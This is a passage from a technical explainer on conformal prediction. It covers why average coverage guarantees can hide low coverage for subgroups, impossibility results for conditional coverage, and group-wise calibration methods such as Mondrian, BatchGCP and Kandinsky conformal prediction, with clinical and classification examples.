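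Judging by the percentages that Zhong and colleagues report, the 64% is probably 14 out of 22 visits, so the true figure could be quite different. In a second cohort, three similar pairs of risk factors had coverage of 88% or 89%, just below the target. The evidence suggests that combinations of risk factors have the lowest coverage, but it comes mainly from a few patients in one cohort.

Checking coverage one factor at a time can completely hide low coverage among patients who have two factors. Suppose 150 patients have factor A, 150 have factor B, and 50 of them are in both groups. If the prediction sets omit the right answer for 15 of those 50 and for nobody else with either factor, coverage is 90% for each factor but 70% for patients with both.

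### What a different score can change

A shared threshold would cover all groups equally if their scores had the same distribution. Designers are free to choose the nonconformity score, so they can try to find one that brings the distributions closer together.

For numerical predictions, one option is to divide the error by an estimate of the local noise, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the scaled residual score. In the blood pressure example, the divisor is 5 for most patients and 15 for the kidney patients. The threshold becomes 1.645, so the ranges extend 8.2 mmHg either side of the forecast for most patients and 24.7 mmHg for the kidney patients, and both groups have 90% coverage.

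This depends on a good estimate of the noise. If the software puts the kidney patients' standard deviation at 10 rather than 15, the threshold is 1.73. Coverage is then 91.7% for most patients and 75% for the kidney patients, which is much better than 48% but still well short of 90%. The kidney patients' range also shrinks to 17.3 mmHg either side, so a flag for wide ranges is less likely to catch them. The guarantee still applies only to the average over all patients.

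Conformalized quantile regression does without a symmetric range. With alpha at 0.1, it works as follows:

1. Fit one model for the value that a patient's outcome has a 5% chance of falling below, and another for the value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Together they give a first range for each patient.
2. For each calibration case, score how far the true outcome lies outside its range. Outcomes inside the range get a negative score.
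3. Find the threshold in the usual way, and move both ends of every new range outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

So the ranges can be wide for some patients and lopsided for others, but the final correction is the same for everyone. If the first range is far too narrow for one small group and about right for the rest, the correction will be too small for that group.

For classification, designers can use adaptive scores. These keep a running total of probabilities that rises slowly when the model spreads its probability over many answers, so more answers stay in the set. On the blood–brain barrier data, an adaptive score raised coverage of the rarer answer from 64.1% to 74.6%. (The 64.1% differs from the 64.8% above because it comes from a separate run of the experiment.) Across the 15 datasets tested by Singh and colleagues, average coverage of the rarer answer was 30.5%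 with the plain score, 55.6% with an adaptive one and 48.7% with a variant that penalises long lists. The adaptive score and the variant also sent more cases to reviewers, flagging 19.8% and 15.7% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the plain score.

Ding and colleagues adjust for rarity by dividing the model's probability for an answer by how common that answer is. For instance, a species that makes up 0.01% of photographs and gets a probability of 1% has a ratio of 100. A species that makes up 2% of photographs and gets 90% has a ratio of 45, so the rare species enters the set first. On the plant photographs, this cut the number of species with coverage of 50% or less from 421 to 180, but the average set grew from 1.6 species to 2.6.

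Better-calibrated probabilities are a limited remedy. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor. With two possible answers and the plain score, this doesn't change the order of the scores. The threshold shifts with them, so every prediction set stays the same.

A score can include a separate adjustment for each class, as Octadion and colleagues' own method does. Their claim that changes to the score cannot even out coverage between classes, because each class needs its own adjustment, is therefore too strong in general. Adaptive scores seem to provide part of this adjustment, since the class-by-class correction helped less when the score was already adaptive. They help less with confident errors, because they estimate a case's difficulty from the model's own probabilities, which make a confidently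 wrong prediction look like an easy case.

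## Why can no method guarantee coverage for every case?

Better scores can narrow the gaps in coverage between groups, but the guarantee still holds only on average. A method can guarantee conditional coverage for any data distribution, but when the features are detailed, it has to send nearly every case to a person, which makes the flag useless. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved this for numerical predictions, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gave a version that includes classification. Later work found that guaranteeing coverage for every large group of cases has much the same problem.

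### An exception that the data cannot reveal

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short version of the proof. It starts by assuming that a method guarantees coverage for every case, whatever the distribution. It then takes any features x that have probability zero of recurring exactly, such as a long list of precise measurements, and any answer y, however absurd.

1. Call the real distribution of cases P. Make an altered distribution by replacing a tiny share ε of all cases with copies of a single case that has features x and answer y.
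2. In the altered distribution, the right answer at x is always y. The guarantee applies to this distribution too, so the prediction set at x must contain y with a probability of at least 1 − alpha.
3. The method has only n labelled cases to work with. The chance that they include even one of the planted copies is at most nε. With 1,000 cases and ε at one in a billion, that is one in a million, so the method behaves almost identically under both distributions.
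4. Under the real distribution, the set at x must therefore contain y with a probability of at least 1 − alpha − nε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, this probability is at least 1 − alpha.

Because y was arbitrary, every possible answer must be in the set at x with at least this probability. If the answer is a number, the range must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − alpha, so its expected length is infinite. With alpha at 0.1, a doctor would have to give at least nine patients in ten an infinitely long range for how much their blood pressure might change.

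(Lei and Wasserman's version has infinitely long ranges with certainty, but their proof assumes coverage for each set of labelled data separately. When coverage is an average over such sets, as it is here, Vovk's figure of 1 − alpha is the right one.)

No proof could raise that figure, because a trivial method attains it. The method ignores the data and returns the set of all possible answers with probability 1 − alpha and an empty set otherwise, which gives exactly the promised coverage for every patient.

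A method that guarantees coverage for every case cannot give short ranges even when the data are well-behaved. The proof holds for every P in which exact features never recur, including very smooth ones. The labelled cases look the same whether or not there is an exception at x, so a method that must allow for the exception has to allow for it everywhere.

The result depends on features that don't recur. If a clinic records only sex and ten-year age band, each combination recurs often, and the clinic can calibrate on each one separately. The number of possible digital photographs is also finite, but this barely weakens the result. If x has a small probability p, changing the answers at x alone gives the same result with np in place of nε. With 10,000 labelled photographs and p equal to one in a billion, the bound drops by a thousandth of a percentage point.

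### What this would do to a flag

If a method guaranteed coverage for every case, each of two possible answers would be missing from the prediction set with probability at most alpha. Both would therefore be in the set with probability at least 1 − 2·alpha. Since every case with both answers in the set goes to a person, the method would flag at least 80% of cases with alpha at 0.1, and at least 90% with alpha at 0.05.

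Vovk tested ordinary conformal prediction on 4,601 emails, some of them spam. With alpha at 5%, only about 1.4% of the test messages, averaged over eight runs, would be flagged because their prediction set contained both labels or neither. The set left out the correct label for 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of other email. Guaranteeing coverage for every message, whatever the distribution, would require flagging at least 90% of messages. In the Stockholm biopsy study, where alpha was 0.1%, the flag rate would have to rise from 22% to at least 99.8%.

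Such a flag would also be poor at telling hard cases from easy ones. With alpha at 0.1, even the easiest cases would go to a person at least 80% of the time, because that minimum applies at almost every x. About the best a designer could do is accept the model's answer for a random tenth of cases and return both answers for the rest. No case then has more than a 10% chance of a miss, even if the model is always wrong. To leave more than a tenth unflagged at some x, the method would sometimes have to return one answer alone and sometimes the other alone, for the same features.

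The maximum chance of a one-answer set falls slightly as the number of possible answers, K, grows. A one-answer set leaves out K − 1 answers, and each answer can be left out at most a fraction alpha of the time, so the chance of such a set is at most K·alpha/(K − 1). For four-option exam questions and alpha at 0.1, that is 13%. Vovk notes that the expected size of the set is at least (1 − alpha)·K, so at the same alpha a classifier with 1,000 categories would give the reviewer a list of at least 900 on average.

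### Guarantees for every large group

Barber and colleagues looked for a guarantee stronger than average coverage but weaker than coverage for every individual case. Their version requires coverage of at least 1 − alpha within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases, again for every distribution. With alpha at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, every group containing at least a tenth of the clinic's patients would have at least 95% coverage, though some rare kinds of patient could still get bad predictions.

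An easy way to get this guarantee is to run ordinary conformal prediction with a target miss rate of alpha × δ, which works because of the alpha/p bound on a group's miss rate. In the example, the overall coverage target rises from 95% to 99.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration cases before any range is finite. This widens every patient's range without identifying which patients are hard to predict.

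Unfortunately, hardly anything better is possible. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average length that ranges with overall coverage of 1 − t could have if their designer knew the distribution exactly. Barber and colleagues proved that, when exact features never recur, any method with the relaxed guarantee satisfies

average length ≥ the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − alpha)/(1 − c·alpha) × L(1 − c·alpha·δ)

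Each value of c gives an easy solution. A designer can aim for a miss rate of c × alpha × δ instead of alpha × δ, and then replace some of the ranges with empty sets at random. The stricter target makes the remaining ranges longer, but the empty sets have length zero and bring the average down. At c = 1 there are no empty sets, and at c = 0 the method is the trivial one from before, which returns everything or nothing. The formula gives the shortest average length among these mixtures, and no method can achieve a shorter one, however it uses the features.

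Suppose that errors in a blood pressure forecast follow the same bell curve for every patient, with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. A range of 9.8 mmHg either side of the forecast would then cover 95% of every group, large or small. A method that must guarantee this coverage for every group containing more than a tenth of patients, without assuming anything about the distribution, needs ranges averaging at least 14.0 mmHg either side. Those ranges are at least 43% wider because the method has to allow for differences between patients, even though there are none in this example.

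The proof shows that a guarantee for groups defined by their features must also hold for groups chosen by their answers. Suppose we draw a very long list of cases from the real distribution and treat it as a population of its own. No two cases on the list have the same features, so any selection from it is a group defined by features, even if someone picked the cases for their highly unusual answers. The guarantee must therefore hold for that group too. If the list is long enough, a sample from it is almost indistinguishable from a sample of the real distribution, so the method must also cover highly unusual answers in the real distribution.

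A guarantee for every group therefore also applies to the group of cases that the method gets wrong. For a fixed set of prediction rules, this leads back to the easy solution. Let m be the overall miss rate. If m were δ or more, the missed cases would form a group large enough for the guarantee to apply, yet with no coverage at all. If m is smaller, we can add correctly covered cases to the missed ones until the group has a share of exactly δ. That group's miss rate is m/δ, which cannot exceed alpha, so m is at most alpha × δ. The same reasoning applies to a classifier. With alpha and δ both at 0.1, its overall coverage would have to be at least 99%, which brings extra flags.

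### Limiting which groups count

Barber and colleagues suggest that a patient cares mostly about accuracy among similar patients, and little about accuracy in an arbitrary tenth of the population. So one can choose a collection of groups in advance and require coverage only for those that make up at least a share δ of the population. The collection might be a list of age bands, or every group made up of the patients within some distance of a central point.

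They also give a method that achieves this for any collection of groups. For a new patient, it finds every sufficiently large group that the patient belongs to, calculates the threshold each group would need, and uses the highest. Whether the resulting ranges are short enough to be useful depends on how rich the collection is.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a collection of groups is. A collection shatters a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some group contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For example, take all the groups made by drawing a straight line across a plane and keeping one side. These groups can split three points that aren't in a row in every possible way, but they can't do this for any four points, so the VC dimension is 3. With d features instead of two, it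 is d + 1, and the same is true for groups of all points within some distance of a center. A list of K groups has a VC dimension of at most log₂K, because shattering m points takes 2^m different groups.

If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled cases, restricting the groups does not weaken the earlier lower bound on length. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so the collection of all groups of photographs with similar pixels has a VC dimension of 10,001. With fewer than 5,000 labelled photographs, guaranteeing coverage for all large groups in this collection is as hard as guaranteeing it for every possible large group.

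This result requires that the collection shatter almost every set of 2n + 2 points, which groups based on distance do, and that the guarantee hold for all exchangeable data. If the guarantee has to hold only for independent draws, Barber and colleagues proved the same bound only for VC dimensions far above n².

At the other extreme, their method is close to optimal when the VC dimension is far below δn/log²(n), where n now counts only the calibration cases. Its ranges are then almost the same as if the designer had known the exact distribution of errors in every group. This comparison is with ranges built around the same model and set by the worst group that the patient belongs to. With δ at 0.1, the expression is about 12 for 10,000 calibration cases and about 75 for 100,000. These figures are rough because the theorem contains unspecified constants. A list of 1,000 groups has a VC dimension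 of at most 9, well below 75. The collection of all groups of similar patients, judged on 100 measurements, has a VC dimension of 101, which is above 75.

Conformal methods can therefore readily guarantee coverage for a short list of named groups. Many collections of groups fall between the two results, and neither theorem shows whether useful ranges are possible for them. Even for simple collections, finding the highest threshold among a huge number of overlapping groups may take too much computation. Barber and colleagues left open both that problem and the question of which collections are worth protecting.

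### What is still possible

All these lower bounds apply to methods that guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. A method without that guarantee can still have excellent conditional coverage on the data it is used on. Plain conformal prediction does in the bell-curve example, where every patient's errors have the same spread.

An exact guarantee for each patient is possible with strong enough assumptions. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the impossibility result from classical theory about statistical tests and contrast it with ordinary linear regression. If the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise with constant variance, the standard prediction interval has exactly the stated coverage for every combination of feature values. The guarantee no longer holds if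 these assumptions are wrong.

A weaker assumption is that the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the features, so we can learn about one patient from similar ones. Lei and Wasserman built a method that keeps the ordinary average guarantee for any distribution. On smooth data, its conditional coverage also approaches the target as the number of cases grows. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a bound for a finite number of cases at one chosen set of feature values, x, if the answers are well behaved near x.

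Such methods improve slowly, however, when there are many features. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives a rate for a method that puts more weight on similar cases. At a basic level of smoothness, the error in conditional coverage shrinks like (log n / n)^(1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of features. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times as many cases with two features and about four million times as many with twenty. The paper keeps ordinary calibration as its main method, partly for this reason.

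The average guarantee limits how many cases can have very low coverage, even without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that at most a share s of cases can have conditional coverage below 1 − alpha/s. With alpha at 0.05, at least 90% of patients have coverage of 50% or more, and at least 80% have coverage of 75% or more. The bound is compatible with the impossibility results because it is zero or less when s is no larger than alpha, so it guarantees nothing for the worst-covered cases. It also doesn't identify which patients are badly covered.

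The bound gets better if coverage varies little from case to case. When v is the variance of conditional coverage across cases, at least a share 1 − s of them have coverage of at least

1 − alpha − √(v(1 − s)/s)

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Colombo estimated v at 0.007 to 0.008 for four conformal methods with alpha at 0.05. With those values, coverage would be at least 68% for nine photographs in ten, compared with 50% from the simpler bound. But the estimates rely on the few nearest neighbours of each photograph, so they are noisy and could miss a small group of badly covered cases.

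Other researchers have changed what the guarantee measures. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the features and limit its norm, mainly the L² norm, which is the square root of the average squared miss rate. Suppose one system misses 10% of cases of every kind, while another misses every case in one tenth of the population and none elsewhere. Both have an average miss rate of 10%, but the L² norm is 0.1 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so a limit of 0.1 would reject the second system.

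Squaring the miss rate gives more weight to small groups where it is high. If the L² norm of the miss rate is at most alpha, a group that makes up a share p of the population can have a miss rate of at most alpha/√p, compared with alpha/p under the ordinary guarantee. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, with alpha at 0.1, the limit falls from 100% to 45%.

Lee and Ren's guarantee is exact for any distribution and any number of calibration cases. It applies to miss rates averaged over neighbourhoods or other weighted selections of cases, because the impossibility result rules out such a guarantee for the miss rate at each exact x. The 45% limit therefore holds only for groups that the averaging doesn't mix with other cases. Lee and Ren tested the method in simulations and on measurements of abalone, a shellfish. In easy settings, where ordinary conformal prediction already had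 fairly even coverage, the method's prediction sets were about the same size as the ordinary ones.

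## Does calibrating each known group separately solve it?

If the groups that matter are few and known in advance, a designer can give each one its own threshold. Vladimir Vovk and others proposed this method, called Mondrian calibration, in 2003. Every group with enough calibration cases then has the intended coverage on average, but the misses can still be concentrated in one kind of case within the group.

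### One threshold per group

The procedure differs from ordinary split conformal prediction only in where the threshold comes from:

1. Before looking at any calibration scores, divide the possible cases into groups so that each case belongs to exactly one.
2. Sort the calibration cases into these groups.
3. In a group with n calibration cases, use the score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−alpha)⌉ as the group's threshold.
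4. For a new case, find its group and apply that group's threshold.

In the blood pressure example, calibrating each group separately gives the same ranges as a perfect estimate of the noise did: 8.2 mmHg either side for most patients and 24.7 mmHg for the kidney patients. The average range is only slightly wider than with a single threshold (9.9 mmHg either side instead of 9.7), because the ranges shrink for nine patients in ten.

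The proof reuses the earlier argument about ranks. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if all the cases are exchangeable, so are the cases within any one group. Swapping two kidney patients doesn't change which positions in the data belong to kidney patients, so a new kidney patient's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the kidney patients' scores. The argument fails if someone defines a group after seeing where the calibration errors cluster. They would need fresh calibration cases to set that group's threshold.

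Calibrating each group separately at the same alpha redistributes misses without reducing their total. In the earlier example with 900 easy and 100 hard cases, a single threshold produced 45 misses among the easy cases and 55 among the hard ones. Separate thresholds with 90% coverage in each group produce 90 misses among the easy cases and 10 among the hard ones.

### How many cases a group needs

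If a group has n calibration cases and no tied scores, setting the threshold at the kth smallest score covers a new member of the group with probability k/(n+1). The largest observed score gives the highest coverage, n/(n+1), which reaches 1−alpha only if the group has at least ⌈1/alpha⌉ − 1 calibration cases. Each group would therefore need at least 9 cases at an alpha of 0.1, 19 at 0.05, and 999 at the 0.001 used in the Stockholm biopsy study.

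For a smaller group, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and the outcome depends on a default in the software. The usual infinite threshold sends the whole group to a person. Zhong and colleagues object that an infinite range tells a clinician nothing, so they use the largest observed score instead. At an alpha of 0.05, the two defaults have very different effects:

| Calibration cases in the group | Position required | With an infinite threshold | Average coverage with the largest score |
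|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | whole group flagged | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | whole group flagged | 80% |
| 9 | 10 | whole group flagged | 90% |
| 18 | 19 | whole group flagged | 94.7% |
| 19 | 19 | not needed | 95% |

If the threshold is capped at the largest score, a group with four calibration cases gets ordinary one-answer sets, with no sign that its miss rate averages 20% instead of 5%. The infinite threshold is safe, but it can add a lot of review work for little gain when a group is just below the size limit. With 18 calibration cases, it sends every member of the group to a reviewer to avoid an average miss rate 0.3 percentage points above the target.

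Even a group well above the minimum may get a poor threshold, because k/(n+1) is only the average coverage over possible calibration sets. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the true coverage of a given threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. With 100 calibration cases and alpha at 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and the group's true coverage has about a 15% chance of being below 87%. A designer with 20 such groups should expect about three to have coverage that low.

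Calibrating at a stricter level again reduces this risk. With 100 calibration cases, the usual threshold is the 91st smallest score, which leaves a 45% chance that the true coverage is below 90%. Using the 95th smallest score reduces that chance to 6%. Coverage then averages 94%, so reviewers also get more cases in which the model's answer was right.

### Borrowing data from outside the group

A group often has too few calibration cases because most of its members were used for training. Cross-conformal pooling uses each case for both training and calibration. Zhong and colleagues divided their patients into ten parts and scored each patient with a model trained without that patient. They then calibrated each part using the scores from the other nine. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group and forecast date from about 17 to about 78, above the minimum of 19 for an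 alpha of 0.05.

The pooled scores come from several different models, so the argument about ranks no longer holds exactly. The proven minimum coverage drops to about 1 − 2·alpha, minus a term that shrinks as the number of parts grows. At an alpha of 0.1, that minimum is below 80%, although coverage with the pooled thresholds in the Alzheimer's study was mostly much closer to the target.

Zhong and colleagues also use a floor. Each group gets either its own threshold or the shared one, whichever is higher:

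group's final threshold = max(group's own threshold, shared threshold)

The floor can only raise a threshold, so no group has lower coverage than it would with a single shared threshold. Averaging the two thresholds for small groups would reduce coverage for those with large errors. With a threshold halfway between 9.7 and 24.7 mmHg, the kidney patients' coverage would be only 75%.

The floor mainly helps small groups that are easy to predict. Suppose a group has four calibration cases and the software caps its threshold at the largest score, which gives average coverage of 80%. If the group's errors are like those of most patients in the blood pressure example, the floor raises average coverage to 95%. If they are like the kidney patients' errors, coverage rises only to 80.5%, because the shared threshold is nearly always lower than the largest of the four scores. The floor also widens the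 ranges of large groups that are easy to predict. The ranges for most patients would go back from 8.2 to 9.7 mmHg either side, wider than 90% coverage requires.

### Calibrating by the right answer

The groups can also depend on the right answer, which protects rare diseases and rare kinds of harm. Since the right answer for a new case is unknown, the software tests each candidate answer against its own group. To decide whether "melanoma" belongs in the set, it compares that answer's score with a threshold from calibration cases that were melanomas, and for "mole" it uses a threshold from cases that were moles.

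If the new lesion is a melanoma, the test for "melanoma" uses the right comparison group, so the set includes "melanoma" with a probability of at least 1−alpha. Whether the set also includes wrong answers doesn't affect coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for any division of the cases by features, right answer or both.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.30 for moles, 0.70 for keratoses and 0.95 for melanomas. A photograph with probabilities of 0.85 for mole, 0.06 for keratosis and 0.09 for melanoma has scores of 0.15, 0.94 and 0.91. With the shared threshold of 0.65, the set would contain only "mole" and nobody would review the case. With separate thresholds, the set would also include "melanoma", so a dermatologist would review it.

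A shortage of calibration cases is more disruptive when groups are defined by answer than when they are based on features. An answer with too few examples gets an infinite threshold, so it appears in every prediction set. Failures made up 1.7% of the truck records, so a calibration set of 1,000 would contain about 17, two short of the minimum at an alpha of 0.05. Every truck's set would then contain "failure", and the software could never pass a truck as healthy without a technician. Among the 1,081 plant species, a single species with too few calibration photographs would send nearly every photograph to a person.

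Clustering reduces this problem by giving one threshold to several answers whose scores have similar distributions. Tiffany Ding and others proposed it in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023). For instance, twenty similar species with eight calibration photographs each would share a threshold based on 160 photographs. The guarantee holds for the cluster as a whole. A species' coverage can fall below the cluster's by at most ε if, for every score, the share of cases at or below that score differs by at most ε between the species and the cluster. The rarest species have too few photographs to show which cluster they resemble, so their placement is partly a guess.

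Achieving the target coverage for each true class also doesn't make every one-answer set reliable. Suppose there are 980 moles and 20 melanomas, with only those two possible answers, no empty sets and exactly 90% coverage for each class. The sets for 98 moles then miss the right answer and contain only "melanoma". At most 18 real melanomas get the same set, so at least 84% of these sets are wrong, and the software acts on all of them without review.

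### Groups that overlap

Mondrian calibration requires each case to belong to only one group, but a patient can be over 70 and also have kidney disease. Each combination could be its own group, but ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 calibration cases would average fewer than ten per group. The method of Barber and colleagues handles overlapping groups by giving each patient the highest threshold of any group they belong to, but its coverage within those groups tends to be higher than necessary.

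Quantile regression offers a more economical solution. The threshold for a case is a baseline plus an adjustment for each group it belongs to, such as one for age and one for kidney disease. To fit these numbers with alpha at 0.1, the software adds up a penalty over the calibration cases:

- If the right answer's score is above the threshold, the penalty is 0.9 times the difference.
- If it is below the threshold, the penalty is 0.1 times the difference.

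It then chooses the baseline and adjustments that minimize the total. At that minimum, a tiny increase in the kidney adjustment adds 0.1 per unit of increase to the total for each kidney patient whose score is below their threshold and subtracts 0.9 for each one whose score is above it. These effects cancel out when 10% of the kidney patients are above their threshold. The same is true of every other adjustment, so each group has about 90% coverage on the calibration data, however much the groups overlap.

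*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) uses this regression in a method called BatchGCP. (This Jung is not the first author of *Trust or Escalate*.) Fitting it took a few seconds on datasets with tens of thousands of cases. The regression adapts to the calibration cases but not to the new one, so with many adjustments, the thresholds can be too low for new cases. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found clear under-coverage in simulations with one adjustment for every 10 or 20 calibration cases.

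Gibbs and colleagues solve this by including the new case in the regression. Its right answer is unknown, so the method tries each candidate in turn, adds that candidate's score to the calibration scores, refits the regression and keeps the candidate if its score is at or below the new threshold. When the candidate is the right answer, the new case has had the same influence on the fit as every calibration case. Exchangeability then carries the coverage in each group over to the new case, and the guarantee is

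1 − alpha ≤ coverage in the group ≤ 1 − alpha + (number of groups) / ((n+1) × group's share of cases)

The lower limit holds for any distribution, but the upper limit also requires that no scores are tied. With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration cases and alpha at 0.1, coverage for a group that makes up a tenth of the population is between 90% and 92%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the upper limit is above 100%, so the method may cover the group far more than necessary and flag far too many of its members. A version that decides borderline cases at random has coverage of exactly 90%.

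If the groups don't overlap, this method is equivalent to calibrating each one separately, so the minimum group sizes still apply. If there are more independent adjustments than calibration cases, the regression can fit any score perfectly, and every prediction set contains every possible answer. Gibbs and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant features made the sets larger.

If a candidate stays in the set, so does any candidate with a lower score. The software therefore only has to find the highest score that passes. It can do this by updating one fitted regression, which is faster than refitting the regression for every candidate. This is still more work for each new case than BatchGCP, which fits the regression once and then only adds up adjustments.

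### Guarantees for weighted populations

The method also works with weights in place of groups. If cases with features x became more or less common in proportion to a weight f(x), coverage would still be guaranteed to be at least 1−alpha. A group corresponds to a weight of 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The regression must include f among its terms, so the guarantee covers only the weightings that the designer chose and sums of them.

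In one test, Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in American communities, calibrating on 650 of them. They weighted the communities in four ways, by the percentage of residents who were Black, white, Hispanic or Asian. Under the Hispanic weighting, for example, a community that was 40% Hispanic counted four times as much as one that was 10% Hispanic. Coverage reached the 90% target under all four weightings. With a single threshold, coverage reached the target only for the unweighted average.

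Weights also help when group membership is uncertain. Gibbs and colleagues tested this on microscope images of cells from different laboratory experiments, where small differences in conditions affected the model's accuracy. The software wasn't told which experiment a new image came from, so they trained a second model to estimate the probability of each experiment from the image and used these probabilities as weights. Coverage was then close to the target for every experiment and cell type, while a single threshold gave very uneven coverage. The test images came from the same experiments as the calibration images, so this doesn't show that the method would work for a new laboratory.

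### Coverage at each threshold

A trivial method that randomly returns either every answer or none can satisfy a guarantee for each group. To rule this out, Jung and colleagues propose multivalid coverage, which requires coverage of 1−alpha among members of each group who have the same threshold.

Their second method, BatchMVP, allows only a limited number of threshold values. It looks for a group and a threshold value whose cases have the wrong coverage, corrects the coverage by shifting the threshold for those cases, and repeats. Each correction substantially lowers the average of the penalty that the regression minimises, so the process stops fairly soon.

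Multivalid coverage still doesn't guarantee coverage among the unflagged cases. A prediction set depends on the model's scores as well as the threshold, so cases with the same threshold can have sets with one answer or several. The misses may all be in the single-answer sets, which are not flagged.

These methods calibrate once, on a fixed set of cases. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) developed a version that handles cases one after another and needs no separate calibration set. Its coverage holds for overlapping groups and for each threshold, even if an adversary chooses the cases. However, Jung and colleagues point out that such methods need the right answer after each prediction. If people review only the flagged cases, the method doesn't get the right answers for the others, so someone would have to check those too.

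### Combining features, answers and uncertain membership

BatchGCP and the method of Gibbs and colleagues define groups by features alone, so neither can protect a group that also depends on the diagnosis, such as "melanomas in patients with dark skin". Mondrian calibration can protect such groups, but only if they don't overlap. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) combine the two approaches in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*. Their method fits one regression for all cases, as BatchGCP does, but its adjustments can depend on the candidate answer as well as the features, so each candidate gets its own threshold.

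Group membership can also be fractional. If age and other records indicate a 70% chance that a patient belongs to a group, the patient counts as 0.7 of a member in the regression. When these probabilities are correct, balancing the weighted misses also balances the misses among the real members, so the software can make predictions without data on who belongs to the group. But the theorem assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, and in practice a designer has to estimate them from data that includes the attribute.

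For any one calibration set, the proven bound on the error in a group's coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Halving it takes about four times as many cases, versus about sixteen times under the earlier bound for BatchGCP. Felipe Areces and others had already shown, in *Two Fundamental Limits for Uncertainty Quantification in Predictive Inference* (2024), that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate in general. The bound is very loose, though. With 10,000 calibration cases, alpha at 0.1 and 90% confidence, one of its three terms alone allows an error of 24 percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

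The method did much better than that in tests. One task was to detect toxic online comments, with 16 overlapping groups based on the demographic attributes a comment mentioned and on whether it was toxic. Group membership was again only estimated. With more than 500 calibration comments per group on average, Kandinsky prediction came closer to the coverage target, averaged over groups, than the three alternatives tested. With 250 per group, simply calibrating toxic and harmless comments separately worked better, although that method didn't improve with more data.

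A second test predicted incomes in up to 31 American states without giving the software each person's state. Kandinsky prediction again had the smallest average error in coverage. But the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered states widened for every method as the number of states grew, even though each state still had 4,000 people in the calibration set.

The methods differ in which groups they allow, what they guarantee and what they need:

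| Method | Groups | Guarantee for each group | Data and computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondrian calibration | Separate; by features, right answer or both | At least 1−alpha, averaged over calibration sets | Enough cases in every group; sorting only |
| Conditional conformal (Gibbs and colleagues) | Overlapping, or weights; by features | At least 1−alpha, averaged over calibration sets | Many more cases than groups; an update for each new case |
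| BatchGCP (Jung and colleagues) | Overlapping; by features | Close to 1−alpha for most calibration sets | Many more cases than groups; one regression |
| BatchMVP (Jung and colleagues) | Overlapping; by features | As for BatchGCP, and also at each threshold | Enough cases at each threshold; repeated corrections |
| Sequential multivalid (Bastani and colleagues) | Overlapping; by features | Close to 1−alpha over a long sequence, at each threshold | The right answer after every case; a light update each time |
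| Kandinsky (Bairaktari and colleagues) | Overlapping or fractional; by features and right answer | Close to 1−alpha for most calibration sets | Hundreds of cases per group in tests; one regression |

### Which cases remain unprotected

All of these methods protect only the groups or weightings that someone has specified, so a combination of two protected groups is not automatically protected. In the earlier example, coverage was 90% for patients with factor A and for those with factor B, but 70% for patients with both. A regression with one adjustment for A and one for B would allow that result. The designer can add the combination as a third group, and adding all 45 pairs of ten attributes takes far fewer adjustments than calibrating 1,024 separate groups. But patients with both factors often have the fewest calibration cases. In the Alzheimer's study, the rarest combinations stayed below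 the target even after pooling and the floor.

Barber and colleagues showed that protecting every large group at once is hardly better than using a much stricter alpha for everyone, so someone has to guess which groups the model does badly on. This can be hard, as it was with the molecules built on a plain benzene ring, which looked entirely ordinary.

Some attributes are also missing from the data. If a hospital never recorded which technician took each scan, it can't calibrate by technician or estimate the probability that a particular technician took a given scan. Fractional membership helps only with attributes that are available for at least some cases.

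Even within a named group, the guarantee is an average. If 8% of the kidney patients are on dialysis, the software can miss all of them and still reach 90% coverage for kidney patients. Calibrating separately for each right answer has the same problem. Suppose the clinic sees 600 melanomas, and 50 of them look so much like moles that the model gives "melanoma" a probability of 5%. If these 50 have the highest scores, they fall within the 10% of melanomas that the threshold can leave out. All 50 then get a set that contains only "mole", and no dermatologist looks at them.

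The unflagged error rate can also stay high in a group whose coverage is on target. With separate thresholds, the 100 hard cases from the earlier example have 10 misses instead of 55, but the software usually has to flag many more of them to achieve this. If it now flags 80, all 10 misses are among the remaining 20, so the software is wrong on half of the hard cases that nobody reviews.

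## Can the threshold be fitted to cases like the one at hand?

Localized calibration doesn't need named groups. It sets a separate threshold for each new case, weighting calibration cases by how closely they resemble it. This works well when difficulty changes gradually with features available to the software. It can't help with errors that look just like correct answers, and it works poorly for cases with few similar calibration cases.

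### Weighting the calibration cases

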